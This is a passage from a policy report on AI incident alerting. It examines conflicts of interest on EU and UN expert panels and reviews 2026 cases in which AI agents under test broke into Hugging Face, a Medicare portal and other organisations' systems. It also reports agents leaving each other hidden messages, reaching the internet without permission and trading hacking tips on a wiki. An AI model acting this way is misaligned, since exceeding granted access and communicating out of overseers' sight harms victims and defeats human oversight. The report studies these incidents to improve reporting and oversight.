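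Article 10 also requires only disclosure for several ties. It has no cooling-off period, so someone could join the panel days after leaving a developer. It doesn't mention shares. It covers a member's own contracts but not expressly those of the member's employer, which matters for members who work at organisations that test models.

Several members have such backgrounds. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton are former OpenAI employees, and Hilton signed the "right to warn" letter of 2024. Article 10 allows past employment and doesn't expressly cover an employer's contracts, so none of this shows that anyone has broken it. The European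 Commission publishes the members' biographies and declarations together.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the Commission might want such people. METR was one of the few outside organisations to examine how OpenAI's agents had behaved. A panel member whose employer has done that kind of work may understand an incident far better than colleagues who have only read about it. But that member might hesitate to support an alert about a developer that could withdraw the employer's access.

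People disagreed about how to handle conflicts of interest before the panel existed. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the idea that the Commission should "actively manage" conflicts. It cited David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who says conflicts of interest have to be eliminated because nobody can manage them. Zenner argued that the best AI experts often have research grants, testing contracts or other links with industry, and that this is acceptable if enough panel members have no such links.

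Zenner's position looks more practical for a body of 60, since a few biased votes rarely decide a large majority. ICCL's position is stronger for the small groups that do most of the work, because a rapporteur and two other members may be the only ones who see a developer's records, and one biased person among them can shape what the other 57 read. The Commission could let testers vote on alerts but not lead a task about a developer that gives their employer money or access.

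The regulation already requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it appoints members to a task. The Commission must also take a member off an existing task if evaluating a model on its behalf could harm their impartiality. But members who start preparing an alert on their own initiative don't need an appointment, so the first requirement doesn't clearly apply to them.

### When recusal counts as a vote against

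The regulation has no rule about recusal from votes. Suppose ten members step aside from a vote on Halden because they have worked for the company or test its models. If an alert still needs 31 votes, 31 of the remaining 50 members (62%) have to agree.

Stepping aside then counts as a vote against the alert, just as an absence does. A member who owns shares in Halden could follow the highest ethical standards by leaving the room and still protect the share price as much as by voting no.

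The table shows how much this could matter if, as in the earlier example of nine judges, each member recognises a real danger 70% of the time and decides independently.

| Members who step aside | Members left | Share needed to reach 31 votes | Chance of an alert with 31 votes needed | Chance if a majority of those left is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 50 | 62% | 92% | 99.8% |
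| 20 | 40 | 78% | 20% | 99.4% |

With 20 recusals, the panel would miss four out of five real dangers, and with 30 it could not issue an alert at all. The exact figures would differ in practice because experts share evidence and blind spots, but recusals would still make the panel miss more dangers.

A strict rule could lead to twenty recusals. If an incident involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once, the rule might apply to anyone who had worked at one of the three, taken a grant from it or tested one of its models.

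The panel's rules of procedure, which must put Article 10 into practice, could set out how to count members who step aside, but without a published version, outsiders can't check whether the rules do this. The rules may not be able to lower the number of votes needed, because the regulation itself requires a majority of "the members". The Commission may have to amend the regulation to count only those entitled to vote.

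Stand-ins could also vote in place of members who step aside. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants it didn't appoint, which it uses to replace members it has dismissed, and it could draw stand-ins from that list. However, they would need time to read the evidence, and there is little time in an emergency.

The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts of interest. If the AI Office didn't want an alert, it could therefore define conflicts broadly and exclude the most worried members. There is no sign that this has happened, but it would be safer to have the panel's chair decide who steps aside and give written reasons, or to have someone outside the Commission decide.

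### A Google DeepMind executive on the UN panel

People who work for AI developers can serve on the UN's scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members include Joelle Barral, the Google DeepMind executive who criticised "investing in fear" in September. Under the resolution that created the panel, members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an affiliation.

One argument for including Barral is that the panel assesses research and does not declare alerts. Without anyone from a leading developer, the panel would depend more on what the companies choose to publish. Her employer is public knowledge, so readers can allow for it, and she is one of 40 members.

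On the other side, the panel assesses risks that her employer may help to create, and its conclusions could affect how strictly governments regulate Google. It also writes about her employer's competitors, as it did in its brief on OpenAI's agents. Readers of her remarks in The Straits Times can't tell how much of her view comes from her experience as a scientist and how much from her position.

The arrangement seems defensible for a body that writes assessments, as long as Barral takes no part in passages about Google or its direct competitors. It would be hard to defend if governments gave the panel the power to declare alerts, because disclosure can't fix the conflict of interest of an executive who helps decide whether to issue an alert about her employer's product.

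### Developers, states and officials

Developers, like experts, have conflicts of interest. A developer that reports its own accident risks fines, lawsuits and lost customers, so it has reasons to wait. It may also be too eager to report a competitor's. If Tarn told the regulator about a fault in Halden's agents, the regulator should use the report as a lead and check it against the grid operators' records. A developer can't recuse itself from reporting on its own systems, because often nobody else has the logs. The practical remedies are the legal duties and insider channels described earlier, and a second source wherever one exists.

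Governments have a similar interest in alerts about their own countries. When WHO's committee discussed declaring a pandemic in 2009, representatives of eight countries that already had widespread outbreaks joined the discussion. According to Cohen and Carter, WHO wanted to hear any reservations from the countries likely to suffer the first economic and social effects. Halden's home government should likewise be able to present its case on an AI alert, but not to vote on it or delay it for long.

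Officials may also have the job of promoting the industry they are supposed to warn about. Jay Clayton would be in that position if Congress gave him the power to issue alerts. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split the agency because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. A government could separate the two roles for AI by having alerts issued by staff who have no responsibility for investment or exports, as Britain does by having analysts set the terrorism threat level.

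An expert can be too close to the alert body as well as to a company. WHO suspended Lawson Ahadzie from the 2009 committee when he joined WHO's staff. The EU's panel has a milder version of this problem because its members depend on the Commission for reappointment and paid tasks.

### Experts who benefit from alarm

Some experts gain when people are frightened. A researcher who has spent years predicting that AI agents will escape human control looks prescient if an alert confirms the prediction, and may find it easier to raise money afterwards. Much research on the dangers of AI depends on donors who already take those dangers seriously. Experts who have called the risks exaggerated have the opposite conflict of interest, because an alert would embarrass them.

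Mandeville and colleagues (2014) studied what academics told British newspapers about H1N1 influenza in 2009. Academics with ties to drug companies tended to rate the risk higher than those without, and were more likely to recommend antiviral drugs. The ties may not have caused the difference, since people who worry about influenza may also be more willing to help companies develop treatments for it.

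Article 10 treats these interests unevenly. It excludes people who have contracts with AI providers, but members who have a grant from a foundation that campaigns about AI risk only have to declare it, and only if it could compromise their independence or appear to. Part of the difference is justified, because a company that is the subject of an alert has a much more direct stake than a foundation. But members should declare both kinds of money in the same detail.

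Everyone who knows the subject has opinions about it, so a panel can't ask members to step aside for having them. It can include people who disagree with each other, as PACE recommended when it asked health authorities to take account of contrary views. It can also ask one member to argue against each alert before the vote.

PACE also suggested a public fund for independent research, trials and expert advice, which drug companies might have to pay into. A similar fund could work for AI. If developers paid a levy and a public body chose the testers, organisations like Apollo Research and METR could examine new models without depending on the goodwill of the companies they assess or on donors with strong views about what they should find.

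## Do those who can raise an alert know in time, and must anyone act?

Independent testers with secure funding would still have to notice a danger before they could report it. In five cases between April and July 2026 that later became well known, AI agents got into other organisations' systems, or tried to, while someone was testing or training a model. Most of the dates in the table come from the AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. The dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, come from emails that a minister tabled in parliament.

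| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | Who first told the authorities or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public by 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own | 5 days; 10 days until the public knew whose agents they were |
| An OpenAI agent gets into a Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the prime minister told the public on 24 September | About 12 weeks; 14 weeks to the public |
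| Anthropic's models get into three organisations' systems | April onwards | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's model gets into three companies' systems | May | Google or its testing contractor, in July | Google told the companies and federal authorities, on unknown dates; The Wall Street Journal told the public on 18 September | About 4 months to the public |
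| Agents in an AISI test target real people and organisations | 25–28 July | AISI | AISI told the public on 4 August | 7 days after the activity ended |

### Most victims didn't notice

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have caught the intruder itself. According to Dubach, a blogger who worked from Hugging Face's timeline, the agents entered its main systems on Saturday 11 July and the company cut them off that Monday. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. This resembles the Halden alert's advice to change passwords, but Hugging Face had no official role and didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI took five more days to come forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

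The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of the company's models put a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it, and nobody traced the package back to an AI test.

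Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

These cases support putting the main duty to report on developers, because they hold the evidence, but they may not have examined it. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, went through 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day. It told the public six days later. Most of the delay came before the check began, when nobody had examined the files for this purpose.

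A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, would therefore have covered only the last week of a delay of three months or more. To shorten the rest, a law would have to require developers to monitor their tests. AISI's case suggests how much that could help, since AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had by then apparently gone on for up to four days. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes a technical paper in which the institute reported that the agents' attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

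### What one OpenAI team saw in May

OpenAI had much earlier evidence of its own. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security incident because agents had overloaded an internal service. The people leading the response didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant. They repaired the service and let the tests resume, and six days after the incident was opened, the agents were inside Hugging Face.

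Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. It is unclear whether the team that saw the messages in May passed on a warning. If it did, the warning failed because no one had to assess it and reply. If it didn't, either the company had no rule requiring staff to report such messages to the people responsible for security, or staff didn't follow the rule. Either way, someone at OpenAI knew of the messages about six weeks before the break-in, and a whistleblower channel would have helped only if that person had realised how serious they were.

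In a related case, outside researchers discovered that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, using its pages to exchange tips on cheating and hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the wiki's moderators had started deleting the pages in June. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI had known for weeks but discussed the case publicly only after Reuters reported it. The company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, its investigators had a precedent to work from, as the technology site TNW noted, but nobody outside the company knows whether they used it.

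### An email to a public inbox

The Medicare case is the best documented, and it shows that a notifier isn't the only one who can lose time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. From the breach to the prime minister's announcement took 97 days:

- Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, during a review of old training and test runs.
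- OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after that.
- The public heard about five days later.

OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Services Australia's staff saw the email on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They began to test the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. At a hearing on 6 October, Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that its staff had considered the breach a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

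The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on all three. That's fair, but waiting for complete information usually makes a report late. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The nuclear accident convention resolves this conflict by calling for a short first message and the details later.

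Services Australia treated the email as routine, though nobody in the government knew on the Thursday that the breach would turn out to be minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An email about agents inside a power grid would have waited in the same inbox for the same day and a half. Australia would need a contact point for AI incidents with someone on duty at night, because a deadline for developers wouldn't prevent that delay.

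OpenAI has since become faster. Kwon said the company now monitors its tests in real time and notifies victims before it understands everything. In the week before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is a single case, reported under intense public pressure, but it suggests that much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

### One contractor, several companies

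The Google incidents happened in tests run by Irregular, an AI security firm. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Accounts of how Google found out differ slightly. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July. In The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google says it detected the incidents in July. Both could be true if Google counts Irregular's message as part of its own detection.

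Google decided not to tell the public. It argued that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company, and it compared the episode to a researcher finding a flaw and reporting it to the owner. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that by September Google was one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse.

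Google's argument is reasonable for the three companies, since Google told them, but it doesn't cover everyone else running similar tests. Anthropic and Google both describe a test in which a made-up company shared its name with a real one, and in both cases the model had internet access it wasn't supposed to have. This is the kind of shared fault that Halden and Tarn couldn't see in the invented example. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told Google within days. The timing suggests that one message led to the other, though the published accounts don't establish it. The kind of coordinator Mehta proposes would have routinely passed the warning on to every developer.

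Earlier notice from Anthropic might have helped AISI too. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July but didn't publicly explain why until 30 July. The trouble in AISI's test began on 25 July, and an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions that the institute recorded. Even a one-sentence notice before then might have led AISI to check its own arrangements. However, Anthropic may have warned AISI privately, and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July had already given every tester a reason to look.

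### How far do these cases generalise?

Developers raised the alarm in two of the five cases, a victim in one and a public evaluator in one. The public learned of the remaining case from the press. Formal channels played a small part. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia's inbox, and Google contacted unnamed federal authorities. Anthropic named no authority in its account. There is no public sign that a company filed any of these cases as an incident report under the AI Act or a US state's AI law, although such reports can be confidential. There is also no sign that a whistleblower, an expert panel or an official with the power to issue alerts brought any of the cases to light.

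The public knows only about incidents that someone disclosed, so the known cases can't establish that developers find most incidents or usually report them. According to Information Age, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and most of those organisations remain unnamed. The famous cases may be the worst, or just the ones that a journalist or a prime minister heard about. Incidents that no developer has looked for are also missing from the public record.

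The five cases also aren't independent. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review and its own search of old records, which uncovered the Medicare breach. Irregular links two of the cases. A second testing organisation published similar findings on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Many people looked in the same places at once after one shock, so a count of incidents per month would mostly measure how hard they were looking.

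Rates aren't much more helpful. Anthropic found trouble in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found it in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. The two organisations set different tasks and gave their agents different access to the internet, so neither figure shows how often AI agents will misbehave in ordinary use. Records of ordinary use may also be worse, because developers log their own tests more thoroughly than a customer logs an agent that books deliveries.

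The cases do show that evidence of a break-in can lie unread for months at a company that takes safety seriously, that victims can miss a break-in completely, and that a government can take over a week to tell its own leaders. To learn how often developers stay silent, a regulator would need to have outsiders search a random sample of logs and compare what they find with what the companies reported. If the outsiders found 20 incidents and the companies had reported 15 of them, about a quarter of incidents would be going unreported.

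### Four kinds of duty to respond

Suppose the Halden alert has gone out on Wednesday, and it asks the regulator to disconnect the agents from outside networks. What the regulator has to do next depends on the kind of duty the law imposes:

1. Under a duty to act, it must disconnect them.
2. Under a duty to act or explain, it must disconnect them or give its reasons for not doing so.
3. Under a duty to reply by a deadline, it must announce a decision by Friday, say, but can decide to do nothing without giving reasons.
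4. Under a duty to consider, it must read the alert.

Aviation has the strictest requirement to act. When the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, airlines may not fly the aircraft concerned until they have carried out the required inspection or repair. Authorities that receive a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board must report what they have done or justify doing nothing, and the Board can tell the European Parliament and the Council if the justification is inadequate. Within two weeks, the AI Office must either act on a qualified alert or close it, but it does not have to explain its decision. WHO's temporary recommendations are among the weakest measures, because governments may decline to follow them.

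The US National Transportation Safety Board gives some idea of what a duty to explain can achieve. It investigates accidents and can't order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board says recipients have accepted more than 80% of its recommendations. The duty to answer can't account for all of these acceptances, because some recipients would have made the same changes anyway and the board may avoid recommending things that nobody will accept.

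An agency can also accept a recommendation and then take years to carry it out. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, and that December the board urged the FAA to reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue its rule until 2008. An AI regulator would need a deadline in hours for its first answer, and someone would have to keep checking what it had done since.

### Did governments follow WHO's recommendations?

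WHO's emergency declarations are the best test of an alert whose recommendations aren't binding. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO advised governments not to impose general bans on travel or trade. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which reviewed the response in 2015, found that nearly a quarter of member states had introduced travel bans or other measures that WHO hadn't called for. Rhymer and Speare's 2017 study of countries' travel rules put the share that exceeded or disregarded the advice at about 30%.

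WHO again advised against travel restrictions when it declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. By 27 February, 38 countries had told WHO about measures that significantly interfered with international traffic, and others may have introduced some without telling it. Yet many governments did too little at home. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen instead of preparing.

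So governments ignored the advice in both directions, and the alert alone didn't get most of them to prepare. But departing from the advice wasn't always a mistake. Some modelling suggests that early travel restrictions slowed the spread of COVID-19 between countries for a few weeks. A legal duty to follow WHO's recommendations would have prevented those restrictions as well as the pointless ones.

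Polio is a more encouraging example. In May 2014 WHO declared an emergency and recommended that countries exporting the virus vaccinate people before they travelled abroad. Within a month, Pakistan began requiring vaccination certificates from departing travellers. The recommendation was specific and fairly cheap to follow, and border officials elsewhere could check compliance. India was already demanding certificates from travellers from Pakistan, so ignoring the advice would have had consequences even though WHO couldn't impose any. An alert asking grid operators to change certain passwords would also be specific and fairly cheap to follow. Other operators could play the role of the border officials by refusing to connect to any that hadn't changed them.

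### When warnings led to treaties

A duty to respond between countries would need an international agreement, and some people expect a frightening incident to produce one. The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI geopolitics, reviewed historical warning events to see when this had happened. It concluded that governments were more likely to reach an agreement if five conditions already held:

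- An institution had the expertise and the standing to bring them together.
- The cause of the event was clear.
- The harm crossed borders.
- The main governments' interests pointed the same way.
- A workable solution was available.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania met few of these conditions. About 140,000 people left the area, American regulators tightened their rules, and the industry set up its own inspection body, but the harm stayed in one country and no treaty followed. Two conventions followed Chernobyl within months, and the review credits them largely to the IAEA. Both sides in the Cold War already belonged to the agency, and it could draft a treaty quickly. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

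Action to protect the ozone layer took longer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying it, and the chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, which turned it from a powerful opponent of regulation into a supporter. COVID-19 did far more damage, yet the pandemic agreement that followed took over three years to negotiate, has no enforcement authority and doesn't include the United States.

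The review is a useful guide but a weak test of the five conditions, because it covers only a handful of well-known cases and its author drew the conditions from those same cases. The Option Space itself describes the result as a rough map. It also counts the revision of the health regulations after SARS as short of a new treaty, though the revised regulations are binding and created the PHEIC. Under a broader definition of success, SARS would count as a success alongside Chernobyl.

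The convention that governments adopted after Chernobyl required them to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but not to close any reactors. The Montreal Protocol imposed costly changes, but only once industry could profit from them. These cases suggest that governments could accept a duty to notify each other about AI risks much sooner than a duty to act on an alert. The channel that the US and China announced two months after the Hugging Face break-in fits that pattern, although it's hard to know how much the break-in influenced their decision.

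The same break-in also supports the review's warning that the cause of an AI incident may be hard to establish. Hugging Face couldn't identify the attacker, and the public learned who it was because OpenAI admitted it. A government might have little reason to be so frank with a rival country.

### Should an alert bind anyone?

Some people want alerts to have little legal force because they fear that declarers will otherwise hesitate. The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX supports this concern. After one of these aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA ordered a cheap change to the flight manual. It then estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft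 the next day, and the FAA followed two days later. Grounding a whole fleet is expensive, so a regulator will want to be very sure first. But critics also blamed the FAA's closeness to Boeing, which would have been a problem even if the FAA's power had been weaker.

Declarers may also hesitate to issue a non-binding alert, because frightened governments and customers may still react to it. Fear of trade bans, for example, can discourage declaring a PHEIC.

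People on the other side of the argument point to February 2020 and to the weeks after OpenAI's team saw the agents' messages in May. In both cases, those who could have acted on a warning sign or an alert carried on much as before. People on this side also argue that a notifier who expects to be ignored will eventually stop reporting, because an engineer has little reason to risk her job to send logs to an office that needn't reply.

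A duty to act or explain seems the best default, because it makes an alert harder to ignore without forcing a drastic response. The regulator in Halden's case might have four hours to disconnect the agents or tell the declarer why it hadn't. To avoid helping attackers, it could give its reasons in confidence and release a public version later. An outright duty to act makes sense only for steps that the regulator can easily reverse and has agreed on beforehand.

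Explaining decisions takes staff time. McNeil reports that the AI Office gained 38 people for its new enforcement work. They have to watch companies from the United States to China, and could explain their decisions on ten alerts a year but not on every incident report. The duty to explain should therefore apply only to formal alerts, and everything else should get a simple acknowledgement. Explanations can also turn into boilerplate, so an outside body should check a sample.

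Drills could show whether binding consequences make declarers too cautious. A regulator could give two groups of duty officers the same files, telling one group that an alert disconnects the agents automatically and the other that an alert only obliges someone to answer within four hours. On the invented figures used earlier, the first group should raise an alert once the danger is more than 29% likely, and the second once it is more than 2% likely. If the first group waited until they were 60% sure, supporters of weaker alerts would have a strong case.

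Finding out whether responders ignore alerts that don't bind them would require records. Each alert body could publish how many of its alerts were answered on time, how many led to action, and how many ignored alerts turned out to be right. Australia may provide an early comparison, because its government plans to pass AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents. Researchers could compare delays before and after such a law, but OpenAI had already gone from 12 weeks to 48 hours without one. They would also need to look at countries that passed no law, to avoid crediting the new rules with an improvement that embarrassment had already produced.
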